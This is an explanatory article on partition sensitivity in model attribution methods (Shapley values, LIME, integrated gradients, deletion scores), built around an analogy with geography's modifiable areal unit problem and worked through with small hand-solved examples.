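# How the choice of input partition changes attribution conclusions about model behaviour

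## What did geographers show about zones, and where do zones appear in attribution?

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", an attribution might give a high score to the region around the dog's head and a score near zero to the grass. People use these scores to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Someone must first divide the input into parts. An analyst could divide a photograph into squares, patches of similar colour or single pixels, and a sentence into words or phrases. This division is called the input partition. Its parts, called units, do not overlap and together cover the input, and each unit receives one score. Partition sensitivity is how much an attribution, or a conclusion drawn from it, changes when only the partition changes.

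Geographers have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s. Many of their statistics describe zones, such as counties or census tracts, and the results can change when somebody redraws the zones. They call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

Zones are "modifiable" because their boundaries are mostly drawn for administrative convenience, and officials can move them. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides the problem into two effects. The scale effect is a change in results from using more or fewer zones, for instance when an analyst merges small census areas into larger ones. The zoning effect is a change in results from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of zones the same.

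Wong illustrates the scale effect with Washington, D.C., which had 188 census tracts in 2000, subdivided into 433 block groups. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.3247 across the tracts and 0.2800 across the block groups, although both calculations covered the same residents. (A correlation runs from −1, where one quantity falls steadily as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together.) The difference is too small to change anyone's view of Washington.

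A small invented case shows that the effect can be much worse than that. Take four cells in a square, each with two measurements, x and y:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A: x = 0, y = 4 | B: x = 2, y = 0 |
| **Bottom** | C: x = 2, y = 8 | D: x = 8, y = 4 |

Across the four cells, the correlation between x and y is exactly zero. We can merge the cells into two zones and average the values in each. If the zones are the rows, {A, B} has the mean (1, 2) and {C, D} has (5, 6), so y rises with x. If the zones are the columns, {A, C} has the mean (1, 6) and {B, D} has (5, 2), so y falls as x rises. The two maps support opposite conclusions, even though each has two zones of two cells.

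Covariance, which gives a correlation its sign, is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, writes the covariance among the original areas as the covariance between the zone means plus the average covariance inside the zones. Averaging the data by zone keeps only the first part, which is why the correlation can reverse. In the four-cell case, the total covariance is zero. With rows as zones, it splits into +4 between the zones and −4 inside them, and with columns the signs swap. The correlation between zone means is therefore positive for rows and negative for columns.

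Real data behave this way too. The best-known demonstration is a 1979 study by Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, the geographers who gave the problem its name. They took the 99 counties of Iowa and correlated the Republican share of the vote with the share of residents over 65. Then they merged the counties into six zones in several ways that a politician or planner might plausibly choose. Manley (2006), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon*, reproduces their results:

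| Zones | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 99 counties | 0.3466 |
| 6 congressional districts | 0.2651 |
| 6 districts proposed by Republicans | 0.4823 |
| 6 districts proposed by Democrats | 0.6274 |
| 6 functional regions | 0.7128 |
| 6 urban and rural types | 0.8624 |

All five regroupings have six zones, so the spread from 0.2651 to 0.8624 is a zoning effect. Openshaw and Taylor then searched for the most extreme correlations that any regrouping could produce. At many scales, the correlations ranged from −0.999 to 0.999. Even with 72 zones, which leaves most counties unmerged, they ranged from −0.579 to 0.927.

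Manley objects that Openshaw and Taylor never checked whether the regroupings behind these extremes were realistic, and that some may have had shapes or populations no authority would accept. Reynolds's simulations give a better idea of what is typical. They used artificial data on the Iowa county map, with a starting correlation of 0.3466, and merged the counties at random 1,000 times at each scale. For one pair of variables, chosen because its results were among the most extreme, ten regions gave correlations from −0.7585 to 0.9003. But the average was 0.22 and the standard deviation 0.26, so if the distribution was bell-shaped, about four in five regroupings had a positive correlation. With 45 regions, the correlations were all positive and ranged only from 0.1497 to 0.4938.

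Having very few zones also produces extreme correlations by arithmetic alone, since a straight line passes through any two points. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, found a nearly perfect negative correlation between population density and Democratic vote share across Idaho's two congressional districts. More informatively, they counted how often researchers face a choice of zones. Of 221 empirical articles that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2016 to 2020, 124 used spatial units, and for 53 of those they could name a plausible alternative unit.

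Some statistics are much less sensitive to the choice of zones than correlations are. In *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem* (2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues randomly merged a grid of 1,024 squares into larger zones, in 1,000 ways at each of ten scales. The average of the zone values hardly changed, except where similar values formed very large clusters. The variance shrank steadily as the number of zones fell.

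A ranking can change with the zones used to calculate it. Manley describes a study by Paul Boyle and Seraphim Alvanides of how Leeds ranked among British cities for deprivation, at a time when the European Commission was offering funds to deprived areas. Leeds initially ranked 56th. It ranked 11th when boundaries were redrawn around smaller populations, and as high as third when scores were taken from individual wards. The differences were large enough to decide whether an area qualified for funding.

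*The MAUP Effect* (Wildfang, 2025), a study of Hamburg, is closer to attribution because it scores each place instead of computing one statistic for the whole map. Wildfang took 2011 census data on German and foreign residents and divided the city in ten ways, including suburbs, postcode areas, districts and grids with cells from 100 to 600 metres wide. The study then placed 10,000 imaginary households at random in the inhabited area and computed a location quotient for each household under each division, which is the share of foreigners in the household's zone divided by the share in the city. For 38.03% of the households, the zone's share of foreigners was above the city average under some divisions and below it under others. The figure for Munich, a less segregated city, was 40.11%. Yet a city-wide segregation index, adjusted for spatial arrangement, was fairly steady in Hamburg, with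 a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.015 across the ten divisions. The household scores were steady only where the mix of residents was even. Wildfang concludes that researchers need a theoretical reason for their zones and should not expect a technical fix.

The modifiable areal unit problem differs from the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of reading a relationship among zones as a relationship among the people who live in them. The modifiable areal unit problem concerns disagreement between results from different sets of zones, and it can arise even when nobody draws conclusions about individuals. Figures that Reynolds quotes from William Robinson's 1950 paper on the fallacy illustrate both. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy in the United States was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for the larger census divisions. Treating the state figure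 as a fact about individuals would be the ecological fallacy, while the difference between the state and division figures is a scale effect.

### What an attribution method needs

Census zones "exhaustively partition a region", according to *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry from UCGIS, an American consortium for geographic information science. An input partition does the same to a photograph or a sentence. The two running examples below show how the common attribution methods work and what follows from this similarity.

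An analyst might divide a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Another option is 49 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that an algorithm groups by colour and position, so their edges tend to follow the dog's outline. Swapping the squares for superpixels could produce a zoning effect, because the boundaries move while the number of units stays at 49. Cutting each square into four could produce a scale effect, because it raises the number of units to 196.

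The other example is the sentence "The film was not good", which a classifier labels as a negative review. One natural partition splits it into its five words. "The film | was | not good" and "The film | was not | good" are two other partitions, each with three units.

An attribution explains one number. This could be the classifier's score for "dog" on the photograph, its score for "negative" on the sentence, or a chatbot's probability for a particular next word. Most methods measure a unit's contribution by removing it and seeing how the number changes, which is called masking. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing part, so masking replaces the part with a value called the baseline, such as black or an average colour for pixels, or a blank token for a word. The choice of baseline matters because a black baseline, for example, leaves the pixels of a black dog unchanged.

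Suppose that in the sentence only "not" and "good" affect the score for "negative", and that masking gives these outputs:

| Words left in place | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" only | 1 |
| "good" only | −2 |
| both | 3 |

"Good" alone counts against a negative label, and "not" alone counts slightly towards it. Together they count strongly towards it, because "not" reverses "good". The numbers are invented, but they are enough to work through each method by hand.

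### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution the units are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine starting from an input in which the baseline replaces everything, and restoring the units one at a time in some order. Each unit changes the output when it arrives. The unit's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

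$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* units, and *v(S)* is the output when the units in *S* keep their real values and the baseline replaces the rest. The bracketed term is the change in output when unit *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*.

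In the example, "not" adds 1 if it arrives before "good" (from 0 to 1) and 5 if it arrives after (from −2 to 3), so its Shapley value is the average, 3. "Good" adds −2 if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0. The two values add up to 3, the difference between the full output and the baseline output. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

The analyst's partition determines *N* before the calculation starts. With "The film | was | not good", the unit "not good" receives 3, and no order separates the two words. This is a group Shapley value because several features are added or removed together. With "The film | was not | good", the unit "was not" receives 3 and "good" receives 0. For the same model and sentence, one analyst would report that "not good" decided the label, and another that "good" played no part in it.

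In the photograph, likewise, *N* can be 49 squares or 49 superpixels, and a square that covers parts of both the dog's ear and the lawn gets one score for both. Using single pixels would avoid that choice of boundaries but require far too much computation. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of units, which means about 563 trillion masked photographs for 49 units, and the image has 50,176 pixels. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of subsets, and analysts use larger units partly to keep the computation manageable.

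### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. The method masks units at random many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. It chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl[f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr]^2$$

where *z* is a list with a 1 for each unit left in place and a 0 for each masked unit, *f(z)* is the model's output for that masked version, and *π(z)* gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. LIME usually also limits how many units may have a coefficient other than zero. The coefficients are the scores.

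If the four masked versions of the example sentence are weighted equally, the best fit gives "not" a coefficient of 3 and "good" a coefficient of 0. These match the Shapley values, but the two methods will usually differ if the weights are unequal or there are more interacting units. The fitted formula misses each of the four outputs by exactly 1 because a sum of separate word effects can't express how "not" reverses "good".

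In LIME, the partition determines the columns of the regression. The standard software splits text into words, so "not" and "good" get separate coefficients unless the analyst joins them. It splits images into superpixels and by default fills a masked superpixel with its own average colour, so redrawing the boundaries also changes the baseline. A superpixel that covers only grass turns flat green, which changes little, while one that covers grass and brown fur turns into a muddy mixture.

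### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, does not switch units on and off. It moves the whole input gradually from the baseline to its real value and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The real value of feature *i* is *x_i*, its baseline value is *x'_i*, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The derivative measures how much the output would change if feature *i* alone changed slightly. These scores also add up to the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline.

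In the example, let *n* and *g* stand for how fully "not" and "good" are present, from 0 to 1, and let the output be *n* − 2*g* + 4*gn*, which matches the table when each is 0 or 1. The sensitivity to *n* is 1 + 4*g*, and the sensitivity to *g* is −2 + 4*n*. Both *n* and *g* rise evenly from 0 to 1 along the path, so the sensitivities average 3 and 0, which are again the scores for "not" and "good".

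With integrated gradients, the analyst usually applies the partition after the calculation. A colour photograph of this size has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and the method scores each one without any choice of regions. The analyst then adds up the scores within squares or superpixels to get something a person can read. In a language model, the path runs through embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or a fragment of one), and the analyst adds up the scores within each token and perhaps within each word or phrase.

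Redrawing the regions therefore does not change the underlying scores, much as redrawing counties does not move the people in them, but it can change how the regions rank. If the scores in each region are added, a large patch of lawn may rank above the dog's eye just because it contains more pixels. Averaging them instead may reverse the order.

### Insertion and deletion scores

In 2018, Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko proposed two tests of attributions for image classifiers. For the deletion score, the tester removes the highest-scored parts of the image first and tracks the model's output as more is removed. If the attribution has found what the model depends on, the output should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion score, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scored parts first. The output should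 then rise early, so a large area is good.

These tests need their own partition, because the tester has to choose how much to remove at each step. If an attribution scored 49 superpixels in the photograph, the tester could still remove either whole superpixels or a few hundred pixels at a time. In the example sentence, deleting "not" changes the output from 3 to −2, and then deleting "good" changes it to 0. Deleting "not good" as one unit changes the output directly from 3 to 0, so the drop to −2 never appears. A comparison of two attributions by their deletion scores therefore depends on the steps of the test as well as the units of each attribution.

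### Two meanings of "grouping"

Writers use "grouping" for two operations with different consequences. Suppose a model decides on loans, and an applicant is 37 years old and earns $42,000 a year. An analyst can treat age and income as a single unit, so that they are included or removed together and share one score. Choosing an input partition means dividing the features into groups in this way. The model still receives the exact values 37 and 42,000 whenever the unit is present.

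The other operation is coarsening the values of one feature, for example by recording the applicant's age as "30 to 39". Age is still a separate unit with its own score, but it is less precise. A developer who coarsens ages before training gets a different model, while an analyst who coarsens them only when summarising attributions averages the scores of 31-year-olds and 39-year-olds together. In images, joining pixels into a superpixel is grouping, and reducing 256 levels of brightness to eight is coarsening.

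The distinction also limits the comparison with geography. When a geographer merges two counties, one average replaces their two values in the analysis. With a superpixel, the model usually still receives every pixel at full detail while the superpixel is present, and the partition determines only which pixels appear and disappear together.

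## Why does an attribution change when the same input is divided differently?

For the sentence "The film was not good", "not good" received all the credit under one partition, and "good" received none under another. With only three or four features, we can calculate every score exactly, so this difference must come from the partition. In practice, when scores are estimated by sampling, sampling error also causes disagreements.

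### Two models small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a model has four features, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both present and 0 otherwise, so *c* and *d* have no effect. If the input is divided into {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, adding {*a*, *b*} raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is 1 and that of {*c*, *d*} is 0. If the input is instead divided into {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, neither unit raises the output alone, and whichever is added second raises it from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

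This is a zoning effect, since both partitions have two units of two features. The first analyst would report that one half of the input decided everything, and the second that the two halves mattered equally. Both calculations are correct, but they can be over-interpreted. The unit {*b*, *d*} scores 1/2 even though *d* does nothing, so concluding from that score that *d* matters would be the attribution version of the ecological fallacy.

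A scale effect occurs, for example, in a model that outputs 1 if *a*, *b* and *c* are all present and 0 otherwise. When the inputs are added one at a time, the last one added gets all the credit. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If *a* and *b* are merged into one unit, only two units remain, and each scores 1/2. The merged unit scores less than the 2/3 that *a* and *b* had in total, and *c* rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though *c* itself has not changed.

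The effect grows with the number of features that the model needs together. If it needs *n* features and an analyst merges *k* of them, the merged unit scores 1/(*n* − *k* + 1). *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives this result for voters who form a bloc. With ten separate features, each scores 1/10. If the analyst merges nine of them, the merged unit and the remaining feature each score 1/2.

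Conditions like these are common in decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests. An input reaches a given end point only if it passes every test on the way. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove that when features are grouped, a path's credit depends on how many groups its tests involve, not how many features. Suppose a lender's tree approves an applicant only if the column "clerk" is 0, the column "doctor" is 1 and income is above $40,000. We compare a doctor who earns $90,000 with a baseline applicant, a clerk who earns $30,000. If the three columns are scored separately, each gets 1/3 of the credit, so occupation appears to matter twice as much as income. If the two occupation columns are grouped, occupation and income get 1/2 each.

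A partition determines which combinations of features can occur. Once *a* and *b* are merged, no masked input contains one without the other. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe this in game-theoretic terms in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to Shapley values and their relatives: "Changing the partition changes the game itself". They conclude that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. They are right about the scores, but the problem remains because people act on the conclusions drawn from them. One partition can lead to the conclusion that occupation mattered twice as much as income, and another to the conclusion that they mattered equally, for the same decision.

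### The general rule

We can work out exactly when a group's score differs from the total of its members' scores. The first step is to split the model's output into interaction terms:

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;T\neq\varnothing} m(T)$$

Here *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are present, as before. The term *m(T)* is the part of the output that appears once every feature in *T* is present and that no smaller set accounts for. It comes from adding and subtracting outputs:

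$$m(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

In the film example, *m* is 1 for "not" and −2 for "good". These sum to −1 and the full output is 3, so *m* is 4 for the two words together. Any model's output can be split this way, but a model with *n* features can have up to 2^*n* − 1 terms.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025, *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*). "Not" therefore gets 1 + 4/2 = 3, and "good" gets −2 + 4/2 = 0.

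Now suppose that an analyst has grouped the features. The term *m(T)* appears only when every group containing part of *T* is present. If *T* meets *k(T)* groups, then those groups share the term equally, however many of its features each one holds. A group *G* that meets *T* receives *m(T)/k(T)*. Scored separately, the members of *G* would have received one share of *m(T)/|T|* for each feature of *T* that lies in *G*. Subtracting one from the other, and adding up over all the terms, gives the rule:

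$$\phi(G)-\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing} m(T)\left[\frac{1}{k(T)}-\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\right]$$

If *T* lies inside *G*, both fractions equal 1 and the bracket is zero. Interactions inside a group therefore have no effect on the difference, however strong they are, and only those that cross a group boundary can change the attribution. In the three-feature model, the only term is *T* = {*a*, *b*, *c*}, with *m(T)* = 1. After *a* and *b* are merged, *T* spans two groups, so the pair's bracket is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 and the bracket for *c* is 1/2 − 1/3 = +1/6, which means the merger moves 1/6 of the attribution from the pair to *c*.

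The bracket is also zero, and an interaction that crosses a boundary has no effect, when each group that *T* meets holds the same number of its features. This is always true of an interaction between two features in different groups. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, a group's Shapley value therefore equals the sum of its members' values under every partition. The film sentence and the four-feature model both have no such interactions. In the four-feature model, the features score 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the two analysts got different results because they added these scores in different combinations. The three-feature model is sensitive to the partition in a deeper way, because the total credit for a set of features changes.

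The count *k(T)* includes every group that the interaction overlaps, so redrawing boundaries in one part of the input can change the score of a unit elsewhere. In a photograph of a dog, splitting the body into smaller units could lower the head's score if the model recognises the dog from an interaction between the head and several parts of the body.

Merging two features raises their total attribution when the other features make them less complementary, and lowers it when the other features make them more complementary. *The Shapley group value* (2014) reports this result, which is due to the economist Ilya Segal. In the three-feature model, *a* and *b* together produce no output without *c* and the full output with it. The presence of *c* makes them more complementary, so merging them lowers their total.

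Scores can also stay the same when the groups behave quite differently. Kępczyński and Skibski describe a game in which A and B together produce one unit of output, C and D together produce another, and no other combination produces anything. Each group scores 1 whether the groups are {A, B} and {C, D} or {A, C} and {B, D}. But in the first case each group produces its output alone, while in the second neither produces anything without the other. An analyst who saw the same scores for both partitions could wrongly conclude that the boundaries made no difference.

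Kępczyński and Skibski propose a different score, the Union Shapley value, which credits a group with a single share of each interaction that involves any of its members. It gives {A, C} a score of 1 and {A, B} a score of 1/2, because removing A and C destroys both units of output. A group's score no longer depends on how the rest of the input is divided. However, the scores need not add up to the output. For example, {A, B} and {C, D} get 1/2 each, although the total output is 2.

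Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, also trace the "conflict of attributions" to interactions. They argue that researchers should accept the conflict as a fact about models instead of designing scores to suppress it. Their score for a group counts only the interactions that include all of its members, so two features that affect the output independently would have a joint score of zero. The score therefore measures how far the features work as one unit, not how much they contribute.

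### When grouping makes no difference

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) compare scoring a group of features as one unit with scoring each feature separately and adding up the scores. They prove that the two methods agree if the model is additive across the groups and the groups are statistically independent. A model is additive across groups when its output is a sum of parts that each use features from only one group. Statistical independence means that the features in one group carry no information about the features in another.

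The first condition rules out interactions across boundaries, as the general rule suggests. The second is necessary in the proof because absent features are handled by taking the model's average output given the features that are present, rather than by using a fixed baseline. If income and postcode are correlated, knowing the postcode also gives information about income, and this creates interactions in *v* that the model does not contain. With a fixed baseline, additivity alone would be enough.

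Jullum and colleagues say that the conditions that guarantee agreement are rarely met in practice, but the two calculations can agree without them. Their simulations, which give some idea of when this happens, used ten features with correlations from 0 to 0.9 and compared the two calculations on 100 test cases, once with three groups and once with five.

For a linear model with independent features, the gap was close to zero. Adding products of features from different groups did not change this, as the general rule predicts, because each product involves only two features. The gap grew as the correlations rose. A further experiment fixed the correlation inside the groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap was small when the between-group correlation was small, which supports the idea that relationships inside a group do not cause the gap.

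In one simulation, a non-linear model with interactions across groups showed a large gap even when the features were independent. This is harder to explain, because every interaction in that model also joins just two features, and such interactions should cancel when the features are independent, whatever their shape. The simulation estimated each average from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may account for some or all of the gap. This result is therefore not good evidence that non-linear interactions between pairs of features cause a conflict.

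When the two calculations disagree, Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the individual features' Shapley values afterwards. They argue that Shapley values are unique and that these sums are not the Shapley values of the groups. This is sound once the groups are chosen, but uniqueness does not help to choose them. They acknowledge that there is "no gold standard for grouping features" and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative.

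### LIME and the Banzhaf value

LIME fits a linear function to a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. Its scores are shares of interactions if it weights all the masked inputs equally, which is not its default. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives the scores that LIME approaches as the number of masked images grows. With equal weights, a superpixel's score approaches the average output when the superpixel is present minus the average output when it is absent.

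This is the Banzhaf value, an older alternative to the Shapley value from the study of voting. It averages a unit's effect over all subsets of the other units, giving each subset equal weight, while the Shapley value averages over all orders of the units. Zheng and colleagues show, as does *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026), that each unit in an interaction among |*T*| units gets *m(T)*/2^(|*T*| − 1). With grouped features, the number of groups *k(T)* replaces |*T*|.

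The Banzhaf value has a property called 2-efficiency, which means that when two units merge, their joint score equals the sum of their separate scores. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, suggest this property could be desirable when units interact. In the three-feature model, *a*, *b* and *c* each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging *a* and *b* gives a unit that scores 1/2.

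Preserving the pair's total does not remove partition sensitivity. The merger also raises *c* from 1/4 to 1/2, so *c* now ties with the pair instead of scoring half as much. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the property does not extend to larger groups. Merging all three features gives a score of 1, while their separate scores add up to 3/4. This happens because each merger preserves the total of the two units being merged but can change the scores of the units that merge next.

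Garreau and Mardaoui studied how LIME scores superpixels for a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and the rest score 0. If the shape is spread over *p* superpixels, each of them scores about 1/2^(*p* − 1). They tested these predictions on an image of a handwritten digit, running LIME five times with its default of 1,000 masked images, and the results matched well.

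The size of the overlap makes no difference to the scores. If a boundary moves so that even a few pixels of the shape fall into the neighbouring superpixel, the original superpixel's score drops from 1 to about 1/2, and the neighbour's rises from 0 to about 1/2. If the shape is spread over four superpixels, each scores about 1/8, and the scores add up to only half of the output. LIME still highlights the right places in all these cases, but the sizes of the scores don't measure how much each superpixel contributed.

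For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, LIME behaves much better. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the score of a superpixel is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar{\xi}_u)$$

where *J_j* is the set of pixels in superpixel *j*, *λ_u* is the model's weight for pixel *u*, *ξ_u* is the pixel's real value and the barred value is its baseline. If the baseline is a fixed colour such as black, each pixel makes the same contribution whichever superpixel it belongs to.

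By default, LIME masks a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour, so a superpixel that exactly covers an object of uniform colour scores zero even if the model relies on that object. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of 100 specific pixels, which are white (1) on a black (0) background. If one superpixel covers exactly those 100 pixels, its average colour is white, so masking it changes nothing. If two superpixels each cover 50 of the white pixels and 50 black ones, their average colour is mid-grey, and each scores 25.

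### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients scores every feature before the analyst groups features into regions, so a region's total score cannot depend on how the analyst divides the rest of the input. This requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the regions, unlike LIME's default.

We compare the methods on the three-feature model. Integrated gradients needs a smooth function, so we use the product *abc* as the output, which matches the original model when each feature is 0 or 1. Along the path from baseline to input, all three features have the same value *α*, and the output's sensitivity to each one is *α*². The average of *α*² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so each feature scores 1/3. The table also includes leave-one-out, the simplest masking method, which removes one unit from the full input and records how far the output falls.

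| Method | *a*, *b*, *c* as separate units | {*a*, *b*} as one unit | *c* after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 1/3 each | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Only leave-one-out and integrated gradients keep *c*'s score unchanged when *a* and *b* are merged. But leave-one-out gives up any connection between a group's score and its members' scores, since two features that each score 1 form a pair that also scores 1. Integrated gradients preserves that connection, but it does not test the effect of removing a region. Removing {*a*, *b*} would eliminate the whole output, which its score of 2/3 does not show.

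Fixed pixel scores don't produce fixed rankings of regions, however. Suppose that integrated gradients gives the four quarters of an image these scores:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 3 |

If the regions are rows, the top scores 5 and the bottom 6, so the more important region excludes the highest-scoring quarter. If they are columns, the left scores 8 and the right 3, so the more important region includes that quarter. An analyst who reports only the more important region would therefore point to different evidence depending on the division. This zoning effect occurs without any interaction between regions and works the same way as merging cells on a map.

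Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME and integrated gradients that helps show how far real image classifiers are from the simple additive case. If a model is roughly linear between the baseline and the image, LIME's scores should be close to integrated gradients summed over the same superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per model, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network trained on the same small images. For three large classifiers of realistic photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, while random lists would score about 0.05.

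An index of 0.35 means that the two lists share about half of their superpixels. Part of the disagreement is probably sampling error in LIME, but the decline in the index from simple to complex models suggests that interactions matter more in the large classifiers. LIME's scores for those classifiers are also the most likely to depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall.

### Recording the same information differently

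Integrated gradients has a different kind of weakness that group Shapley values do not share. Analysts can often record the same facts in several equivalent ways. For example, a lender could store the number of payments less than three months late and the number more than three months late, or the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Either pair can be calculated from the other. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) argue in *Why Groups Matter* that the overall score for late payments should not depend on which pair the lender stores.

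Their example is a model that predicts default from the two kinds of late payment and income:

$$f=\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3)$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The applicant has no short late payments (*x*₁ = 0), 40 long ones (*x*₂ = 40) and an income of 20 (*x*₃ = 20). The baseline is zero for all three columns. Either the long late payments or the income alone would push the probability almost to 1. The short late payments match the baseline and score zero, so the other two columns share the credit. Late payments as a whole therefore score about 1/2.

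Now the lender stores the total and the number over three months. Both are 40, and the model, rewritten to use the new columns, makes the same predictions. (Chen and colleagues mistakenly print 20 for both columns, but this does not affect the result.) Any of the three columns is now enough by itself, so each scores about 1/3. The change in how the data is stored therefore raises the score for late payments as a whole by a third, to about 2/3.

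If the two late-payment columns form one unit, its Shapley value is about 1/2 either way. Chen and colleagues prove that no reversible recoding inside a group changes the group's Shapley value. The value stays the same because the model receives either all of the group's real information or all of its baseline information, and the format of that information cannot affect the output.

Summed integrated gradients also stay the same under this recoding, and under any other that only adds, subtracts or rescales columns, but not under one that introduces ratios. In a bankruptcy example, Chen and colleagues replaced a company's retained earnings with the ratio of retained earnings to total assets. The combined score of the two balance-sheet columns fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with integrated gradients, and from 0.66 to 0.50 with summed Shapley values. The example is slightly artificial because the baseline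 company has no assets, so its ratio is zero divided by zero and someone has to choose a value for it. But the general point holds, and ratios are common in financial models.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a worse record leads to a higher score. In one model, either of two late-payment features raises the predicted risk and a third feature lowers it. When they raised the first feature from 2 to 4, the combined late-payment score fell from 1.33 to 1.16 with summed Shapley values and from 2.00 to 1.50 with integrated gradients, so a riskier applicant's late payments appeared to matter less. The group Shapley value stayed at about 1.00.

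Chen and colleagues found the same thing with a model trained on a public credit dataset. They took an applicant with several late payments and changed one from 30 days late to 60 days late. The combined late-payment score fell with both summed methods but not with the Owen value, which first calculates group Shapley values and then divides each group's score among its members.

These results support scoring late payments as one unit, but they don't cover the boundaries between groups. The group Shapley values could still change if the lender moved income into the same unit as late payments, or split late payments into two units. A group Shapley value can depend on boundaries elsewhere but not on how the analyst describes the features inside the group, while the reverse is true of a summed integrated gradient. The Owen value doesn't avoid this trade-off, because its scores for individual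 features also depend on the grouping. In the three-feature model with *a* and *b* grouped, it gives *a* and *b* 1/4 each and *c* 1/2.

### How far the comparison with geography holds

The comparison with geographic zoning is closest for integrated gradients, where new boundaries change only the group totals. Shapley values have a looser parallel with Reynolds's formula, which splits a covariance into a part between zones and a part inside them. Redrawing a partition similarly moves interactions from between groups to inside one of them, or the reverse. Averaging by zone loses the part of the covariance inside the zones, but a group Shapley value includes the interactions inside the group in full and loses only the information about which features were responsible.

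A more practical difference is that an analyst with access to the model can run it again. Statistical offices often publish figures only for zones, partly to protect people's privacy, and a geographer who has only those figures cannot work out what other boundaries would have shown. A model will produce an output for any masked input. With four features, the outputs for the 16 possible masked inputs are enough to calculate the scores under all 15 possible partitions. With ten features, 1,024 outputs are enough for all 115,975 partitions. A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to run every masked version, but an analyst can still try a second or third partition and check whether the conclusion holds. Like the geographer, someone who has the finished scores but no access to the model cannot work out what other partitions would have shown.

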